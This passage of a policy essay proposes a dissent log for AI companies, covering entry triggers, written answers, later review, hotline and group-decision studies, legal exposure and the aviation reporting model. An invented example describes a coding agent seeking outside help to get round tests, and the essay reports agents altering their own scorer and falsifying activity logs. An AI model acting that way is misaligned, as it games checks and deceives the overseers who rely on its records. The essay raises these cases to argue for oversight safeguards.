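Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines the US government taking over the development of the most advanced AI. The project would have a dissent channel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's expert panels. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel that requires leaders to resolve an objection over one that only makes them aware of it, because most of the important disputes would be technical.

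### Which decisions open an entry

Four kinds of decision should open an entry automatically:

- starting a training run above a set size
- letting staff or automated agents use a new model inside the company
- releasing a model to customers or publishing its weights
- removing or weakening a safeguard, such as a filter or a monitor

The company would open an entry whether or not anyone objected. The entry would list the people who worked on the evidence, and each of them would mark "agree", "object" or "no view". An entry without objections would then show that these people had at least been asked. Some will mark "agree" to avoid trouble, but they will have to do it under their own names.

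A company can open a log entry on time only if it knows when it is making a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 75% for its rules on who decides to release a model and on what basis. It suggested that the company be clearer about when it makes that decision and whether it revisits it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. If a company opened an entry for every one, staff would soon be ticking boxes without reading them. A better compromise is to let anyone open an entry on a smaller decision. The OpenAI reviewers who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user could have opened one.

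Any employee or contractor should be able to file an objection, and so should outside evaluators who work with the model. The log should accept second-hand objections as well as first-hand ones, and it could note how the filer learned of the problem. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, found that second-hand reports to company hotlines did more on average to help prevent lawsuits and fines than first-hand reports, which were more often about minor matters such as a broken thermostat.

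### What an entry holds

This table shows the parts of an entry, with an invented example.

| Part | Who writes it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Project lead | Give a coding agent access to the open internet during internal use |
| Claim | Filer | The agent will use the connection to get round tests it can't pass |
| Evidence | Filer | It looked for outside help in 4 of 200 test runs |
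| Predicted harm | Filer | It breaks into another organisation's system; 5% within three months |
| What would change the filer's mind | Filer | 1,000 monitored runs without another attempt |
| Answer | Decision-maker | Accepts in part. Supervised runs get the connection and unattended runs don't. Remaining risk 1% |
| Review | Someone from another team | After three months, no break-in. Staff stopped two attempts during supervised runs |

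Each entry would include a probability and a date, so that the reviewer can check the prediction later. "This is risky" could mean 1% or 50%, and a manager in a hurry will probably assume the lower figure. People resist putting a number on a hunch, though, and 5% can look more precise than it is.

Asking what would change the filer's mind shifts the argument from attitudes to tests. In the example, the project lead could run the 1,000 tests instead of arguing. Companies don't reliably state what would change their own conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues published after the companies had written the reports. None of the three reports concretely specified what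 evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

A form that demands a lot of detail can also discourage people from filing. Welch and Stubben found that hotline reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that people who file such reports often want to see who will talk to them before they share the rest. The log should therefore accept a two-line objection, then give the filer a couple of days and some help to complete it.

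### The written answer

The decision-maker should answer the objection in a signed, written response that states which parts they accept, gives reasons, and estimates the chance of the predicted harm. Under these rules, the OpenAI executives who cited the schedule in response to warnings about monitoring could still have done so, but they would also have had to estimate the risk they were accepting.

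Five working days seems a reasonable deadline for answering a dissent, and the company shouldn't act on the disputed decision until it has answered. In an emergency, such as an urgent security fix that weakens another safeguard, a second executive could allow the company to act first and answer within two days. A filer who thinks the answer misses the point should be able to appeal once, to the board committee that oversees safety.

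An objection would delay a decision for a few days but not block it. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and let any technical employee stop a training run at once. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. This would be safer if an AI system could do serious harm within hours, though Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use the power for sabotage. A company could adopt both, because a dissent log is too slow for emergencies.

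### The later review, and who can read or delete entries

When the decision-maker answers an objection, the log should include a review date, perhaps six months after a release. A reviewer from another team then records whether the predicted harm happened, whether it could still happen, and what the company changed because of the objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such reviews to judge a decision by how people made it. The reviewer would ask whether the people responsible disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. To limit hindsight bias, a second reader should grade the decision-maker's answer before anyone knows the outcome.

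The people named in an entry and the board's safety committee should be able to read all of it. Other staff should see a short version without names or technical detail, so they can tell whether objections ever change anything.

Nobody should be able to delete an entry for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, or while a litigation hold applies. People could add dated corrections, as auditors do. A filer could also withdraw an objection, but the log would keep it and mark it as withdrawn.

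An AI company also has to protect the log from its own models. During the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their activity logs, according to the UN scientific panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. An AI company's agents should therefore have no permission to change the dissent log.

### Worked example: 100 releases

The figures in this example are invented. A company makes 100 releases, staff log objections to 30 of them, and 4 of the 100 go wrong.

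| | Releases | Went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a logged objection | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Without one | 70 | 1 | 1.4% |
| All | 100 | 4 | 4% |

If each of the three contested failures led to a lawsuit, a court would see three warnings that came true. The log also contains the 27 objections whose warnings did not come true.

Those 27 objections were not necessarily mistakes. If the 30 filers had each put the chance of harm at 10%, they would have expected 3 failures, which is what happened. At 50%, they would have expected 15 and been far too pessimistic. Some of the 27 releases may also have gone well because the company acted on the objection, as in the coding agent example, so the review has to record what changed.

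The log can also help the company decide which releases to test longer. Suppose two more weeks of testing per release would have caught every fault. Extra testing of the 30 contested releases would have taken 60 weeks and prevented three failures, or 20 weeks per failure. Extra testing of the other 70 would have taken 140 weeks and prevented one.

Four failures are too few to prove that the objectors had good judgment. If staff had picked 30 releases at random, there would have been about an 8% chance that at least three of the four failures were among them. Staff may also have objected mainly to the biggest releases, which everyone knew were riskier. Comparing the objectors' estimates with their managers' would show whether the objectors saw anything the managers had missed, but it could take years to collect enough cases.

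### What studies of similar systems have found

No study has tested a dissent log at an AI company. The closest evidence comes from company hotlines and from laboratory experiments on groups.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft, gives the sizes of these effects. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between companies) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid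 20.4% less.

Stubben and Welch think that reports help managers fix problems before they reach court. Another possibility is that good managers both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits. In the earlier draft, companies that used the hotlines more were more profitable, and companies with weaker corporate governance were less likely to use them actively. The study controlled for related differences between companies, but nobody can measure all of them. Personnel matters made up 54.9% of reports and workplace safety only 8.1%, so the results may not carry over to technical disputes. Still, the study casts doubt on the fear that inviting internal complaints leads to more lawsuits.

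*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied real disagreement. Students chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Each student received only part of the information, which made the best candidate look worse than the others. The students first chose alone, and the experimenters then put them into groups of three based on their choices, so any disagreement was genuine. A group could identify the best candidate only by sharing what its members knew.

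| Views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all three were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when nobody started with the right answer, mainly because it made groups discuss the choice more thoroughly. Groups that disagreed brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed from the start. One group that agreed chose without exchanging any information.

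The benefit of disagreement among students who were all wrong only just reached statistical significance. A similar experiment in 1985 found no benefit, with 12% of the groups set up to disagree choosing correctly, against 24% of those set up to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also caution that reading a different opinion on paper may not have the same effect as discussing it. A log should therefore collect people's views before the meeting and put any objection on the agenda.

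A company might instead assign somebody to object. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) by having groups discuss a management problem. Charlan Nemeth describes the design in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Four people communicated by computer over eight rounds. In the groups with dissent, one of the four was an accomplice who typed the same scripted arguments every time. In some of these groups the accomplice seemed to be a sincere dissenter. In others the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the other members believed that the accomplice agreed with the arguments, believed that the accomplice disagreed, or believed neither.

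Afterwards, the participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter produced more and better ones. The devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when everyone knew the advocate believed the arguments. Nemeth suggests people don't take a role-player seriously because they can't change that person's mind.

Other studies have found more benefit from devil's advocates. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less likely to keep backing a losing investment if their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may work best when there is already some real disagreement. A company would probably do better to ask everyone for their honest view than to appoint a devil's advocate.

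### Objections and replies

Company lawyers will worry most about plaintiffs using the log. Stubben and Welch write that some managers see a hotline as a "digital paper trail that could be subpoenaed in litigation". But plaintiffs already get objections from emails and chats, usually without a considered reply. A log would add the reply and the objections that weren't borne out. A plaintiff can use the company's own statements against it, but the company would need a hearsay exception to show jurors its own log, probably the one for business records. Entries that staff made routinely would have a better chance of qualifying than memos the company collected after being sued. Still, a log will make some cases worse for the company, because a manager's written dismissal of a serious warning comes close to proving conscious disregard.

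The log could also make people ask fewer questions, as publishing meeting transcripts did at the Federal Reserve, so it should cover final decisions but not design meetings. That limit won't help staff who fear that objecting will harm their careers, as some did at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that companies might log a challenge only after the decision, when it could no longer change anything. Automatic timestamps would expose late entries. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is more informative than the number of objections. A company could raise that figure by encouraging trivial objections and accepting them, so an independent reviewer should check a sample of the objections.

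Disagreement takes time. The student groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others. In the invented example, 30 releases would each wait up to five working days for an answer. Staff could avoid much of this delay by filing while the final tests are still running. If they don't, a company racing a competitor will be tempted to call every release an emergency, so the review should also cover how often the company used the exception.

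AI executives also fear that protecting dissenters will let staff freely release trade secrets, according to Transformer. An internal log wouldn't permit anyone to disclose anything, but it would collect the company's doubts about its own safeguards in one place, which would make it a target for theft. The company should keep technical details in a restricted attachment and leave the claim and the answer in the main entry. Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply the same principle to the public summary, letting a company withhold a record's contents but requiring it to disclose that the record exists.

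Finally, some people will file to protect themselves. Stubben and Welch mention the worry that underperforming employees about to lose their jobs will make frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. Such a person may still be right, so the company should respond to the evidence regardless of motive. Asking for evidence and a probability makes empty objections easier to spot. Somebody who objected to all 100 releases in the example would have been right about 4% of them, which is no better than chance. But the company shouldn't use these scores in appraisals, because people who feared a bad score would stop filing.

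### Auditors and anonymity

A company that keeps its log to itself can ignore it without anyone noticing. Sharing it with an outside auditor makes that harder, as long as the auditor is independent of the company. To judge that independence, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the pension. The outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit would be well suited to read the log.

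It is less clear whether filers should give their names. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a surrogate represent a dissenter who wants to stay anonymous. Among the hotline reporters that Welch and Stubben studied, 71.5% gave their names, so most people may not need a surrogate. On a small team, colleagues can often work out who wrote an anonymous objection, because only two or three people ran the test it describes.

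Hiding the author can also weaken the message. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups worked on corporate decisions. In one version, an AI system reworded the minority's private messages and mixed them with its own arguments, so nobody could tell who had objected. People in the minority took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied. The majority discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine, so the dissenters felt ignored even though the system had passed on their views. A person relaying the objections might do better, but would have trouble answering technical questions.

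Filers should probably be able to choose whether to be anonymous. They would use their names by default, and if they asked for anonymity, only the person who runs the log would know who they were. That person should not report to the managers making the decisions.

### Legal protection and the aviation model

Aviation has the best-known system of protected reports. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, and NASA took over running it in 1976 because pilots didn't trust a regulator that could suspend their licences.

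NASA removes the names from the reports it receives and adds many of the reports to a public database. It also sends each reporter a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds that a pilot accidentally broke a rule, the receipt can spare the pilot a fine or suspension, as long as the pilot reported within ten days and has no other recent violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

An AI company could copy the receipt immediately by giving each entry a number and a date. Former employees could then prove they had filed an objection, even without access to the company's systems.

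The rest of the aviation model is harder to copy. Pilots often report their own mistakes, so a promise of leniency gives them a reason to report. A dissenter is usually reporting someone else's decision and needs protection from an employer, not a regulator. NASA also removes identifying details, which a dissent log would need to prove later who had received a warning.

Airlines run their own reporting programmes, and courts have disagreed about whether crash victims' lawyers can obtain the reports. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida gave limited protection to American Airlines' reports in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to recognise such protection after a Comair crash in Lexington. The rule for hospitals is clearer. A 2005 federal law generally keeps reports they prepare for specialised patient safety organisations out of lawsuits,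 though patients can still get their medical records.

A similar law for AI companies could keep log entries out of civil suits while letting regulators read them and plaintiffs obtain the underlying test results. Managers would probably answer more frankly. But people harmed by an AI system would lose some of their best evidence that the company had been warned. Legislators could limit that loss by protecting an entry only if the company had answered it on time and not punished the person who filed it.

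No law shields an AI company's dissent log from its opponents in court, so a company that starts one now should expect them to read it. Employees who file dissents can't be certain of legal protection either, because whistleblower law mostly leaves out disagreements over judgement. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' whistleblower complaints, regards legal protection for using dissent channels as "untested" even for those employees.
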